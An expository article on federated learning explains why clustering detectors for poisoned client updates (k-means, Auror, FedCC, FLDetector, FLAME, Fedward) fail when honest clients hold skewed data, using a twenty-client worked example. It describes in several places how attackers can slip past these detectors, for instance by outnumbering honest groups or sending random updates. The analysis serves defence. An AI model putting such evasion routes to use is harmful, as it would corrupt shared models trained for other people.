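# Why clustering detectors in federated learning misjudge clients whose data differ

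## Federated learning, poisoned updates and what clustering detectors assume

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that never leave their owners, called clients. Clients can be phones training a model to predict the next word on a keyboard, or hospitals that are not allowed to share patient images with one another. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own examples and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the method and described the version that most later work builds on.

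The server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot directly check their work, and a client that sends a harmful update can spoil the model for everyone. A common defence is a clustering detector, which groups the incoming updates by similarity and discards the groups or isolated points that it takes for attacks. This works well when honest clients hold similar data and therefore send similar updates. But many real clients hold quite different data, so their honest updates also fall into several groups.

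### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, wₜ. Each selected client k runs gradient descent on its own nₖ examples, usually for several passes, and ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between these and wₜ is the client update, Δₖ. The server then averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data behind it, and adds the result to the model:

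wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ/n) Δₖ

where n is the number of examples that the selected clients hold together. The new model goes out to another random selection of clients, and the cycle repeats.

Some studies weight all clients equally, so a clinic with a hundred patients moves the model as much as a hospital with ten thousand. *Breaking the Illusion* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in a test of detectors with 100 clients, 25 of which take part in each round.

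An update is a list of numbers, one for each parameter. Even the small network that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits had 1,663,370 parameters. A detector compares these lists, or shorter summaries of them, and has little other information to use.

### Poisoned updates and the search for outliers

An attacker is a client that sends a poisoned update, perhaps because malware has taken over the phone. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) separates attacks by their goal. An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor, or targeted attack, changes the model's answers only on a few inputs the attacker chooses. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training photos of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model recognises cars as accurately as before, except that it classifies green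 cars with the mark as birds. The mark is the trigger, though some backdoors use an ordinary feature instead, such as the green paint.

Backdoors are harder to notice. The attacker in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) aims for high accuracy on both the model's ordinary task and the backdoor, so checking only overall accuracy would not reveal a successful attack.

Attackers also differ in their methods. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training examples and then trains normally. In update poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can send any numbers. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* treats data poisoning as a special case of update poisoning, since poisoned data reach the server only as an altered update. An attack may need only a few devices. The survey cites experiments by Bhagoji and colleagues in which 10% of the devices planted a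 backdoor despite anomaly detection at the server.

The server can look for attackers by comparing the clients' updates with one another, which takes much less computation than examining each client's model separately for hidden triggers. Methods that examine models separately typically try to reconstruct the trigger, which Ye and colleagues consider too computationally demanding to repeat for many clients in every round. Comparing updates relies on honest clients all training towards the correct labels, so their updates should lie close together, while a backdoor should push the attackers' updates away from the rest and make them outliers.

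The comparison needs a reference, however, and the server does not know which clients are honest. *EnCAgg* (2026) assumes that the server knows at least two honest clients and can measure the others against them. Most clustering detectors have no known honest clients, so they treat the behavior of most clients, or of the largest group, as normal.

### How clients' data differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every client's examples are independent draws from the same distribution, as when all the data are shuffled and dealt out at random. Each client's dataset is then a fair sample of the whole, so apart from chance, all clients' updates change the model in the same way. Data are non-IID when the clients' datasets come from different distributions. The datasets can differ in several ways, and researchers usually create these differences by dividing up a public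 dataset.

| Kind of skew | What differs between clients | Usual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Label skew | The proportions of the classes | A fixed number of classes per client, or a random split, Dir(α) |
| Feature skew | The look of the inputs | Noise that grows from client to client, or different writers |
| Domain skew | The look of one and the same class, strongly | A different image source for each client |
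| Quantity skew | The amount of data | Random, unequal dataset sizes |

McMahan and colleagues devised the oldest simulation of label skew, which is also one of the harshest. They sorted a set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces of 300 images and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so most clients had images of only two digits. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this method by giving each client k classes at random and dividing each class's examples equally among the clients that hold it.

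Dir(α) gives finer control. It uses the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019), each client draws its own mix of classes from this distribution. With a very large α, all clients get the same mix, and as α approaches zero, each client is left with a single class. Researchers disagree on how much skew is severe. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity, while Ye and colleagues call 0.5 moderate and use 0.1 for high skew.

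Papers also use the symbol α for two different procedures. Some draw a mix of classes for each client, whereas Li and colleagues divide each class's examples among all the clients in random proportions. Under the second procedure, a client that gets small shares of most classes has little data overall. With 100 clients, ten equally large classes and α = 0.1, the standard deviation of a client's dataset size is about 95% of the average size. An experiment on label skew done this way therefore also tests the effect of quantity skew. The survey *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024) warns of such side effects, and adds that the heavy attention to label skew may lead researchers to overlook other kinds of skew.

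To create feature skew, researchers commonly divide the images evenly among clients, then add random noise that increases from the first client to the last. The noise level is written Gau(σ), but σ sets the variance in the benchmark by Li and colleagues and the standard deviation in the tests by Ye and colleagues. Gau(0.1) therefore means noise about three times as strong in the benchmark. A more natural alternative is FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds the work of different writers, whose slant and stroke width vary.

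With domain skew, even examples with the same label can differ greatly between clients. One client may hold scanned handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and another digits photographed on house fronts (SVHN), so their sevens have little in common. Li and colleagues say they leave out cases where the same label comes with different features, which they consider mainly a matter for another branch of federated learning. But their illustration of feature skew shows such a case, since for every digit, the MNIST and SVHN images lie well apart in the features that a trained network extracts.

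To simulate quantity skew, researchers draw the clients' dataset sizes from a Dirichlet distribution, written qDir(α), and fill each dataset with random examples. Real data usually mix several kinds of skew. In a set of loan applications that Ye and colleagues use, each of the 51 clients represents one state, and the states differ in both the number of applications and the applicants' recorded characteristics.

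### Why skew moves honest updates apart

The last layer of a classifier has one set of weights per class, and training on an image raises the weights of its own class and lowers those of the others. An honest client with only cat and dog images therefore raises the cat and dog weights and lowers the ship and truck weights, while an honest client with only ship and truck images does the opposite.

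In an experiment with five label-skewed clients, *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) compared the shared model before and after a client's local training. Training raised accuracy on the classes the client had many examples of and lowered it to almost zero on the classes it lacked. Medical data have milder versions of the same imbalance. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) lists a client with 12,413 skin images in eight classes, where the most common class makes up 34.0% of the images and the two rarest make up 1.0% and 0.9%.

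A backdoor also affects the last layer, because the attacker changes labels, and Ye and colleagues note that changed labels show up most clearly there. An unusual last layer can therefore indicate either an attack or a client whose data contain no ships.

### Honest majority and majority cluster

Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *SpectralKrum*, observe that most guarantees for robust averaging rest on honest updates that gather tightly around one mean. Under strong label skew they can instead spread over several separate centres. Recent clustering detectors still depend on the single centre in one way or another:

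- *GShield* (2025) looks for the dominant, dense cluster of updates and presumes it honest. The paper advertises a method without assumptions about how client data are distributed, but this presumption is one.
- Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, take the appearance of more than one cluster as a sign of attack. Their detector then divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller. Two honest groups and no attacker at all would set it off, provided the clustering picks them up.
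- *SRFed* (2026) uses k-means, which needs the number of clusters in advance, and discards the one cluster whose members agree least with their own centre. It has to discard a cluster in every round, attack or no attack.

The usual justification for trusting the larger group is the assumption of an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the clients are honest. But an honest majority does not guarantee that the honest clients will form a majority cluster.

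Let β be the attackers' share of all clients, and s the largest honest group's share of the honest clients. Honest clients make up 1−β of the total, so the largest honest group makes up s(1−β). Suppose the best case for the detector, in which it puts each honest group in its own cluster and all the attackers together in another.

- An honest majority requires β < 1/2.
- Picking the largest cluster is right only if s(1−β) > β.
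- Requiring a majority cluster, as the detector FLAME does with the density-based method HDBSCAN, works only if s(1−β) > 1/2.

With IID data there is a single honest group, s equals 1, and all three conditions reduce to β < 1/2, so the difference between them is easy to miss in experiments with uniform clients. With skewed data the conditions differ. If β = 0.2 and there are five equal honest groups, each honest group holds s(1−β) = 0.16 of the clients and the attackers hold 0.20, so the attackers form the largest cluster although 80% of clients are honest. With g equal honest groups, the largest-cluster rule tolerates attackers only up to a share of 1/(g+1), which is a third for two groups and a sixth for five. The majority-cluster rule already fails with two equal honest groups and no attackers, since neither group exceeds one half.

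The table gives the value that s must exceed for each rule to work.

| Attackers' share β | Largest cluster: s above | Majority cluster: s above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The two rules also fail differently. When the attackers outnumber each honest group, the largest-cluster rule keeps the attackers and discards every honest client. When no cluster reaches one half, the majority-cluster rule has no cluster to keep, and the outcome depends on how the detector handles that case.

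A detector can do a lot of harm even when it keeps an honest cluster, as intended. With β = 0.2 and s = 0.3, the largest honest group holds 24% of the clients, more than the attackers' 20%. The detector keeps that group and discards the other 70% of the honest clients.

The inequalities must also hold in every round, and the shares vary with which clients are drawn. If 30 of 100 clients are attackers and the server picks 25 at random, the average round contains 7.5 attackers, with a standard deviation of about 2. Their share commonly ranges from 22% to 38%, and the required s in the table changes a lot across that range.

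This is the favourable case, since real clustering can merge an honest group with the attackers, and attackers can deliberately imitate an honest group. *Byzantine-Robust Clustered Federated Learning* (2023) assumes several honest clusters instead of one, and it sets its limit on the attackers' share for the worst case, in which they all target the smallest honest cluster.

### A population of twenty clients

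A small made-up example makes it easier to compare detectors. Suppose that an update has only two coordinates, so that each client is a point in a plane, and that 20 clients form three tight groups:

- 9 honest clients at (0,0)
- 7 honest clients at (10,0)
- 4 attackers at (8,3)

Here β = 4/20 = 0.2 and s = 9/16 = 0.56. The largest honest group holds 45% of all clients, which is enough for the largest-cluster rule but too little for the majority-cluster rule.

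The distances matter as much as the numbers. The two honest groups are 10 apart, while the attackers are 3.6 from the smaller honest group at (10,0) and 8.5 from the larger one at (0,0). Judging by distance alone, it is reasonable to cluster the smaller honest group with the attackers.

### Measuring detection and damage

A detector's detection rate is the share of attackers it discards, and its false positive rate is the share of honest clients it discards. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that discards every client has a perfect detection rate. Ye and colleagues call the detection rate the true positive rate. Instead of the false positive rate, they report the true negative rate, which is the share of honest clients the detector keeps, so the false positive rate is 100% minus their figure. They average both reported rates over all rounds.

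In the population of twenty clients, a detector that finds the three groups and keeps only the largest discards all 4 attackers and 7 of the 16 honest clients. Its detection rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 44%.

The attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy, is the share of trigger inputs that the finished model misclassifies as the attacker wants. Main-task accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. An untargeted attack has no trigger, so only main-task accuracy measures its damage.

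A detector can catch every attacker and still move the average further from the honest one than the attackers would have. With equal weights, the average of the 16 honest updates in the example is (4.4, 0). Averaging all 20 clients, attackers included, gives (5.1, 0.6), which is 0.9 away. The detector removes every attacker but keeps only the nine clients at the origin, which gives (0, 0). That is 4.4 away, more than four times as far. Distance is not the same as harm, since a backdoor may need only a small shift in the right direction. But losing the seven honest clients still matters, and the detection rate does not measure that loss.

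Main-task accuracy may barely reveal it either. If a test set had the same class shares as the skin-image client in *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew*, a model that misclassified every image in the two rarest classes would lose at most 1.9 percentage points of accuracy.

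## Two clusters, one honest: k-means and the choice of k

Early clustering detectors were designed on the assumption that clients form two groups, honest ones and attackers, and used k-means to separate them. This standard algorithm divides points into k groups, and the user chooses k beforehand.

K-means starts with k provisional centres, often picked at random from the points. Each point joins its nearest centre, then each centre moves to the mean of the points that joined it. These two steps repeat until no point changes cluster. Neither step can increase W, the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. The algorithm can stop at a poor solution, so programs usually run it from several starting positions and keep the result with the smallest W.

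In the population of twenty clients described above, k = 2 allows three divisions that leave each group whole:

| First cluster | Second cluster | W |
|---|---|---|
| 9 honest | 7 honest and 4 attackers | 33 |
| 9 honest and 4 attackers | 7 honest | 202 |
| 16 honest | 4 attackers | 394 |

By the k-means criterion, the division that separates the attackers from the honest clients is the worst of the three, because it puts two honest groups that are 10 apart into the same cluster. K-means chooses the first division. If the detector then keeps the larger cluster, it keeps 7 honest clients and all 4 attackers, and discards the other 9 honest clients. Its detection rate is 0% and its false positive rate is 56%. The attackers' share of the average rises from 20% to 36%, and the average ends up 5.0 away from the honest one, compared with 0.9 without a detector.

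### Auror: a vote over single parameters

Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016), in *AUROR*, built their detector for an early form of collaborative training in which users send the server gradients with noise added for privacy. Auror does not cluster whole updates. It looks at one parameter at a time:

1. For each parameter, k-means divides the users into two clusters according to the values they sent during the first ten passes of training.
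2. If the two centres are further apart than a set threshold, Auror marks the parameter as indicative of an attack.
3. For each indicative parameter, any cluster with fewer than half of the users is suspicious.
4. Auror discards users who fall into suspicious clusters on more than half of the indicative parameters, and the server trains the model again without them.

If no parameter exceeds the threshold, Auror finds no attack and keeps every user. The vote in the last step protects honest users who send a few odd values. In one test, attackers labelled sevens as eights, and Auror found 64 indicative parameters, all in the last layer. Two honest users were each placed in the suspicious cluster three times, far below the limit for removal.

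In tests with 30 users, 10% to 30% of them attackers, Auror caught every attacker on both handwritten digits and German traffic signs. The attack success rate stayed below 5%, and accuracy was at most 3 percentage points lower than without an attack. With a lone attacker among the traffic-sign users, the detection rate fell to 60%. Detection also failed when attackers poisoned less of their data. With 20% attackers on the digits, Auror caught all of them when they poisoned 18% of their images but none when they poisoned 14%, although the attack succeeded only 34% of the time at that lower level.

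All users had equal shares of the same dataset, with no deliberate skew. Shen and colleagues note that the right threshold depends on how the training data are distributed, and they set it at 0.02 for the digits and 0.0045 for the traffic signs. Label skew makes the threshold harder to set, since it separates honest clients in the last layer, where all of Auror's evidence came from.

The twenty clients show the difficulty if each coordinate counts as a parameter. On the first coordinate, k-means separates the 9 honest clients at 0 from the other 11 clients, and the centres are 9.3 apart. On the second, it separates the 4 attackers from everyone else, and the centres are 3 apart. The result depends on the threshold:

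- Below 3, both parameters are indicative. The 9 honest clients are in the minority on one and the attackers on the other. Neither group exceeds half, so Auror discards nobody.
- Between 3 and 9.3, only the first parameter is indicative, and Auror discards the 9 honest clients.
- Above 9.3, no parameter is indicative.

No threshold catches the attackers. The first case ties exactly because it has only two parameters, but the same conflict occurs in a real network. Skew and attacks both create indicative parameters, and the vote goes against whichever group is in the minority on more of them.

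When the skew is more fragmented, the vote can keep honest clients and attackers alike. With the digits sorted by label, for example, most clients hold two of the ten digits, and roughly a fifth of the clients hold any given digit. Each digit has an output bias, a last-layer parameter that directly raises or lowers its score. Clients that hold a digit raise its bias and form the smaller cluster there. Judged on the ten output biases alone, a typical honest client is therefore suspicious on two and stays. The attackers in Auror's main tests filled their whole training set with images of one digit under one false label. On the output biases, such an attacker looks like a client that holds a single digit, so it is suspicious on only one and also stays, unless other parameters expose it.

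### FedCC: one similarity score per client

*FedCC* (Jeong, Son and colleagues, 2022) gives each client a single score, the similarity between the second-to-last layer of its model and the same layer of the global model. The server measures this similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which comes from research on comparing different neural networks. K-means then divides the scores into two clusters, and the server averages only the models from the larger cluster.

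FedCC discards the smaller cluster because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, the server does not know whether the attackers are the clients more similar to the global model or the less similar ones. This rule relies on attackers being fewer than half of the clients. FedCC has no counterpart to Auror's threshold and discards a cluster in every round. If the clusters are equally large, it discards whichever one k-means numbered first. Most of the tests have ten clients, so a five–five split is a real possibility.

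The choice of similarity measure matters a lot when the data are skewed. Jeong and colleagues compared several measures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Under one untargeted attack, cosine similarity led to 68.8% accuracy with IID data but 10.0% with Dir(0.2), which is no better than guessing. CKA led to 70.2% and 43.2%, a much smaller drop, though it did not have this advantage under every attack they tried. They measured the model's accuracy and its confidence in the backdoor answer, but not how many honest clients FedCC discarded.

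Reducing each client to a single score can help by making different honest groups look alike. Suppose the server measures each of the twenty updates' distance from their average. The two honest groups are then 5.1 and 4.9 away and the attackers 3.8, so k-means with k = 2 picks out exactly the attackers. But if the server measures distance from the unchanged global model, at (0,0), the honest groups are 0 and 10 away and the attackers 8.5, so k-means again puts the attackers with the second honest group. FedCC is closer to this second case because it compares clients with the global model, although the measure it uses, CKA, is not a distance.

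### When two is the wrong number

Two clusters are too few for the twenty clients. With k = 3, k-means recovers the three groups exactly, but the server still needs a rule for choosing which of them to trust. The table compares three such rules, first for the original honest groups of 9 and 7 clients, then for honest groups of 13 and 3 in the same places.

| Rule | Discarded with honest groups of 9 and 7 | Discarded with honest groups of 13 and 3 |
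|---|---|---|
| k = 2, keep the larger | 0 attackers, 9 honest | 4 attackers, 3 honest |
| k = 3, keep the largest | 4 attackers, 7 honest | 4 attackers, 3 honest |
| k = 3, drop the smallest | 4 attackers, 0 honest | 0 attackers, 3 honest |

Dropping the smallest cluster removes every attacker and no honest clients in the first population. In the second, the smallest cluster is honest, so dropping it raises the attackers' share of the average from 20% to 24%. Using two clusters, which failed badly in the first population, catches every attacker in the second and removes only three honest clients. The populations differ only in the sizes of their honest groups, which the server does not know.

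Fixing k = 2 also makes the detector discard honest clients when there is no attack, because k-means then returns two clusters for any data with at least two different points. Without the attackers, the original population splits into its honest groups of 9 and 7, and the detector discards the group of 7. If the honest clients instead form a single group with normally distributed scores, the best cut goes through the middle, and the detector discards almost half of them. This split reduces W by 64%, so it may look meaningful.

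Two common statistics can help choose k. The silhouette compares a point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, b:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Values near 1 mean that the point fits its cluster well and lies far from the other clusters. Analysts usually try several values of k and choose the one with the highest average silhouette. For the twenty clients, the average is 0.89 with k = 2 and 1.00 with k = 3, so this method correctly gives three groups. But the silhouette is undefined for k = 1, so it cannot by itself show that the clients should not be split.

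The gap statistic can. It compares W with the value expected for points spread evenly over the same range:

Gap(k) = average of log Wₖ for evenly spread points − log Wₖ for the data

The procedure starts at k = 1 and adds a cluster only if this raises the gap by more than chance would explain. Splitting evenly spread points on a line in two reduces W to a quarter of its value, so real data count as two clusters only if splitting them reduces W further. Splitting normally distributed scores reduces W only to 36%, so they remain one cluster.

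If the 16 honest clients instead form two tight groups of 9 and 7, W falls almost to zero when k-means separates them. The gap statistic then finds two clusters, and the silhouette is close to 1, although there are no attackers. Both statistics are designed to count groups and can't show why a group exists.

### FLDetector: count first, then split

*FLDetector* (2022) uses the gap statistic to decide whether to flag any clients. The server predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, using an estimate of how gradients change as the model changes. The further a client's actual updates are from the predictions, the higher its suspicion score. The server then applies the gap statistic to these scores. If it finds only one cluster, it discards no clients. If it finds more, it uses k-means to divide the clients into two clusters and flags the one with the higher average score, whatever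 its size.

This improves on FedCC for some kinds of skew. An honest client with unusual data can still get a low score when its updates are far from everyone else's, as long as those updates are predictable. The two honest groups in the example could have identical scores even though they are 10 apart.

Problems arise if unusual data also make a client harder to predict. Suppose, for illustration, that 9 honest clients score 1, the other 7 score 3 and the 4 attackers score 4. The alarm goes off, and k-means puts the scores of 3 and 4 in one cluster. FLDetector then discards all the attackers along with 7 honest clients, for a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 44%. FedCC's rule would keep this mixed cluster because it is the larger one. Without the attackers, the alarm would still go off, and FLDetector would discard the same 7 honest clients.

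The theorem in *FLDetector* assumes IID data, and in the paper's experiments accuracy drops once the skew passes a level that depends on the attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) later found that FLDetector could not identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributed this to non-IID data. Its method assumes two categories of honest clients and gives each client two scores for its influence on the model. Honest clients score high on both or low on both, while attackers score high on the first and low on the second. The second score helps distinguish an unusual honest group from attackers, which cluster sizes cannot do.

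Mármol Campos and colleagues still used this sequence in 2025, except that their detector flags the smaller cluster.

### Comparisons under skew

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Fedward*, compared three clustering detectors against a backdoor attack in which each attacker plants a different piece of the trigger. FedCC uses k-means, FLAME uses HDBSCAN, and their own detector, Fedward, uses an adaptive form of OPTICS. Like HDBSCAN, OPTICS is density-based, meaning that it groups points that have enough close neighbours. Fedward uses the updates to calculate what distance counts as close.

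Their main measure of the clustering is AER, the rate at which malicious models escape it (100% minus the detection rate). They varied the share of poisoned data (15.625%, 31.25% or 46.875%) and a "non-IID data rate", NIR (25%, 50% or 75%). They do not give the number of clients or the attackers' share, or explain exactly how NIR changes the clients' data, so the numbers are hard to relate to Dir(α) or to the conditions on β and s.

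With non-IID data, k-means missed about 76% of malicious models. HDBSCAN's results varied a lot with the settings, with an AER of about 34.5% in one Fashion-MNIST test and 23.9% in one CIFAR-10 test. Adaptive OPTICS missed no malicious models on MNIST. With 31.25% poisoned data and an NIR of 25%, its AER was 14.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.6% on CIFAR-10.

The attack success rates under FedCC give a more complicated picture. These are averages over all training rounds, in percent, with 31.25% poisoned data:

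| Dataset | IID | NIR 25% | NIR 50% | NIR 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9 | 97.7 | 96.1 | 86.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.3 | 94.0 | 73.5 | 9.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 92.7 |

On MNIST, FedCC fails as soon as the data are non-IID. Main-task accuracy hardly changes, from 97.6% with IID data to 97.5% at an NIR of 25%, so monitoring it would not have revealed the failure. On Fashion-MNIST, FedCC fails at the first two non-IID settings but works again at the third. On CIFAR-10, it fails even with IID data, so skew cannot fully explain the failure there.

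Adaptive OPTICS clearly did best in these tests, but this does not show that it is the better clustering algorithm, because each detector clusters different information. FedCC uses similarity scores from one layer, whereas Fedward first replaces every value in a layer with the layer's largest magnitude, keeping only each value's original sign. AER also does not count the honest clients that a detector discards, so a method could get a low AER by keeping very few clients.

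Fedward also relies on the majority-cluster assumption. It sets the minimum cluster size at half the clients plus one, which is 11 of the 20 clients in the example. Neither honest group is that large. The smaller honest group and the attackers, however, are the two groups closest together, and they have 11 members combined.

*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how clients' updates spread out when attackers change labels. Five of the 20 clients were attackers, which labelled the T-shirts and trousers in Fashion-MNIST as bags. To visualise the updates, the paper uses principal component analysis (PCA) to project them onto the three directions in which they vary most. With IID data, the honest clients' updates were close together and the attackers' were well apart from them. When 90% of each client's images came from its own favoured classes, the honest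 clients' updates were also far from one another, so the attackers' no longer stood out.

The paper calls PCA a clustering method, but PCA projects the points without assigning them to groups. The result is therefore a useful picture of the problem, but it doesn't include detection or false positive rates. Another algorithm might still find a boundary that isn't visible in three dimensions.

A rule based on cluster size would have failed even with a perfect boundary. The 20 clients had four mixes of classes, with five clients for each mix, and the attackers made up one of these groups. Here β = 0.25 and s = 1/3, so each honest group holds s(1−β) = 0.25 of all clients, the same share as the attackers. With k = 4 and flawless clustering, the server would get four clusters of five clients and could not use size to choose among them.

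*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors often misclassify honest clients as malicious, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together. K-means with k = 2 can fail on such a mixture even when the data are IID, because there are then three groups, the honest clients and two kinds of attacker. If the untargeted attackers send updates far from all the others, they can form one cluster by themselves, leaving the backdoor attackers in the other with the honest clients.

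## Keeping only the majority cluster: FLAME

An attacker who controls several clients can cause this failure of k-means on purpose by having some of them send random updates. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) shows how this defeats Auror's clustering. FLAME's detector does not fix the number of clusters and requires only that the cluster it keeps contain more than half of the clients.

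### How the filter picks a majority

FLAME's filter uses HDBSCAN, and with N clients it works as follows:

1. The server computes the cosine distance between every two updates, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Two updates in the same direction have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1.
2. It connects the clients in a minimum spanning tree, the set of N − 1 links that joins them all with the smallest total distance.
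3. Starting with each client on its own, it adds these links from the shortest to the longest. Each link merges two groups into a larger one, and the record of these mergers is the merge tree.
4. Every group in the merge tree with at least N/2 + 1 members is a candidate.
5. HDBSCAN calculates a stability value for each candidate from its size and the length of its links. The server keeps the candidate with the most even density and discards all other clients.

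Any two groups in a merge tree are either separate or one inside the other. Two majorities always overlap, so all the candidate groups are nested. FLAME therefore only decides how large a group to keep and never has to choose between separate groups.

After filtering, the server shortens ("clips") any remaining update that is longer than the median, averages the updates and adds random noise to the result. Nguyen and colleagues designed the filter to remove the updates with the most impact and relied on the noise to remove what was left of a backdoor. In a test with 40 attackers among 100 clients, removing the backdoor with noise alone took so much noise that main-task accuracy fell to 54.2%. With filtering and clipping, a tenth of that noise was enough, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Clipping and noise can hide the filter's mistakes, so a low attack success rate does not show that the filter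 found the attackers.

### The twenty clients

Distances in the plane can stand in for cosine distances in the population of twenty clients. The shortest links first connect the members of each tight group. The next link, 3.6 long, joins the 4 attackers to the 7 honest clients at (10,0). The last one, 8.5 long, joins these 11 to the 9 honest clients at the origin. As in Fedward, a cluster needs at least 11 members, and only two groups qualify:

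| Candidate | Honest clients kept | Attackers kept | Attackers' share | Distance from the honest average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second honest group and attackers | 7 | 4 | 36% | 5.0 |
| All clients | 16 | 4 | 20% | 0.9 |

Either choice admits every attacker. The first gives the same result as k-means with k = 2, and the second is the same as having no filter.

Without the attackers, FLAME would still remove honest clients in this example, a fault that Nguyen and colleagues criticize in two-cluster detectors. N would be 16 and the minimum cluster size 9, so the larger honest group, with 9 clients, would become a candidate. Because this group is much denser than the full set of 16, the filter would keep it and discard the other 7 honest clients.

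### What the two settings assume

One of HDBSCAN's two main settings, min_cluster_size, is the smallest group that the user wishes to consider a cluster (hdbscan documentation, *Parameter Selection for HDBSCAN*). FLAME sets it to N/2 + 1 so that attackers who make up less than half of the clients cannot form a candidate cluster by themselves. This works well only if more than half of the clients are honest and also closer to one another than to the attackers.

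Attackers can form a majority of the chosen cluster even when most clients are honest. If a fraction β of all clients are attackers and they all get into a cluster of the minimum size, they make up almost 2β of it. Honest clients are therefore guaranteed to outnumber attackers in the cluster only if β is at most about a quarter. With β = 0.4, nearly 80% of the cluster can be attackers.

Lowering the minimum cluster size weakens even this guarantee. If the minimum is a fraction f of all clients, the attackers' share of the chosen cluster can reach β/f, and once β reaches f, they can fill a cluster on their own. If the minimum is a quarter of the clients, honest clients are sure to outnumber attackers only if β is below an eighth.

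A lower minimum does let HDBSCAN find smaller honest groups. In the population of twenty, it gives these clusters:

| min_cluster_size | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 4 | 9 honest; 7 honest; 4 attackers |
| 5 to 9 | 9 honest; 7 honest with 4 attackers |

With a minimum cluster size of 4, HDBSCAN recovers the true groups, and the server again has to decide which of them to trust. With a minimum of 5 to 9, the attackers are too few to form their own cluster, so HDBSCAN leaves them with their nearest neighbours. Raising the minimum to exclude small groups of attackers can therefore merge them with honest clients.

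The other setting, min_samples, determines how many close neighbours a client needs before HDBSCAN treats it as close to any of them. HDBSCAN first finds each client's core distance, which is the distance to its nearest neighbour if min_samples is 1 and to its fourth-nearest if it is 4. According to the hdbscan documentation's *How HDBSCAN Works*, the algorithm then treats two clients as at least as far apart as the larger of their core distances. If min_samples is 1, the distances don't change, because no client is closer to another than to its nearest neighbour. If it is 4, a client with only three similar clients counts as distant even from those three.

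A high min_samples works well only if every honest client has several others like it. It makes a group of four attackers look sparse, but it also makes four hospitals look sparse if they are the only ones treating a rare disease. FLAME sets min_samples to 1, the lowest value.

Two defaults of the hdbscan library matter to anyone who rebuilds FLAME with it. If min_samples is unset, it takes the value of min_cluster_size, so each client's core distance would reach past half of the other clients. The library also does not return a single cluster unless the user allows it. FLAME's minimum cluster size leaves room for only one cluster, so under this default every client would count as noise.

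### FLAME's own tests

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 photos and network traffic from household devices. A backdoor attack that limits how far its updates differ from honest ones had a 0% success rate against FLAME on all three datasets, and main-task accuracy was at most 0.4 percentage points lower than without an attack.

The filter's own results are less impressive. What the paper calls the true positive rate is the attackers' share of the discarded clients, not the share of attackers that the filter discards. Its true negative rate is the honest share of the clients kept. Subtracting both from 100% shows the mistakes:

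| Data | Honest share of discarded clients | Attackers' share of kept clients |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 77.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 76.2% | 13.8% |
| Device traffic | 40.5% | 0% |

On the Reddit data, the filter removed every attacker but also discarded 3.5 honest clients per attacker. Reddit users write about different things, so skew could be the cause there. Skew cannot explain the CIFAR-10 result, because the clients in that test held random images. A likelier reason is that a single broad cloud of honest updates contains many possible majorities, each nested inside a larger one, so the filter can keep the dense core and discard the rest.

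A separate CIFAR-10 experiment tested both mild and stronger skew. It divided the clients into ten groups, one per class, and varied the share of each client's images that came from its group's class. At 0% the data are IID, and at 100% each client has images of a single class.

With 100 clients and 20 attackers, as in the paper's standard setup, each honest group then has about 8 members. A majority cluster needs at least 51 clients, so it has to combine at least seven honest groups, or the attackers and at least four honest groups.

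At high skew the filter missed the attackers, but the attack success rate stayed at 0% because FLAME added more noise. Main-task accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.9% when 60% of a client's images came from its group's class to 91.0% at 100%. However, these results come from a single round, when the model was close to its final accuracy and had already learned all ten classes, so discarding some groups once could do little damage. The experiment does not show the effect of discarding the same groups from the start of training.

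The filter failed more clearly in a test where attackers tried to close the gap between themselves and the honest clients. Of the 200 clients, 80 were attackers, and each attacker poisoned a random share of its data, from 5% to 20%. The filter discarded no attackers, and only 33% of the clients it kept were honest. It must therefore have kept all 80 attackers and about 40 of the 120 honest clients, for a detection rate of 0% and a false positive rate of about 67%. Filtering raised the attackers' share of clients from 40% to about two thirds.

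With the filter alone, the attack success rate was 100%. The full version of FLAME reduced it to 0%, with a main-task accuracy of 100%, although its filter performed hardly any better than the filter used alone.

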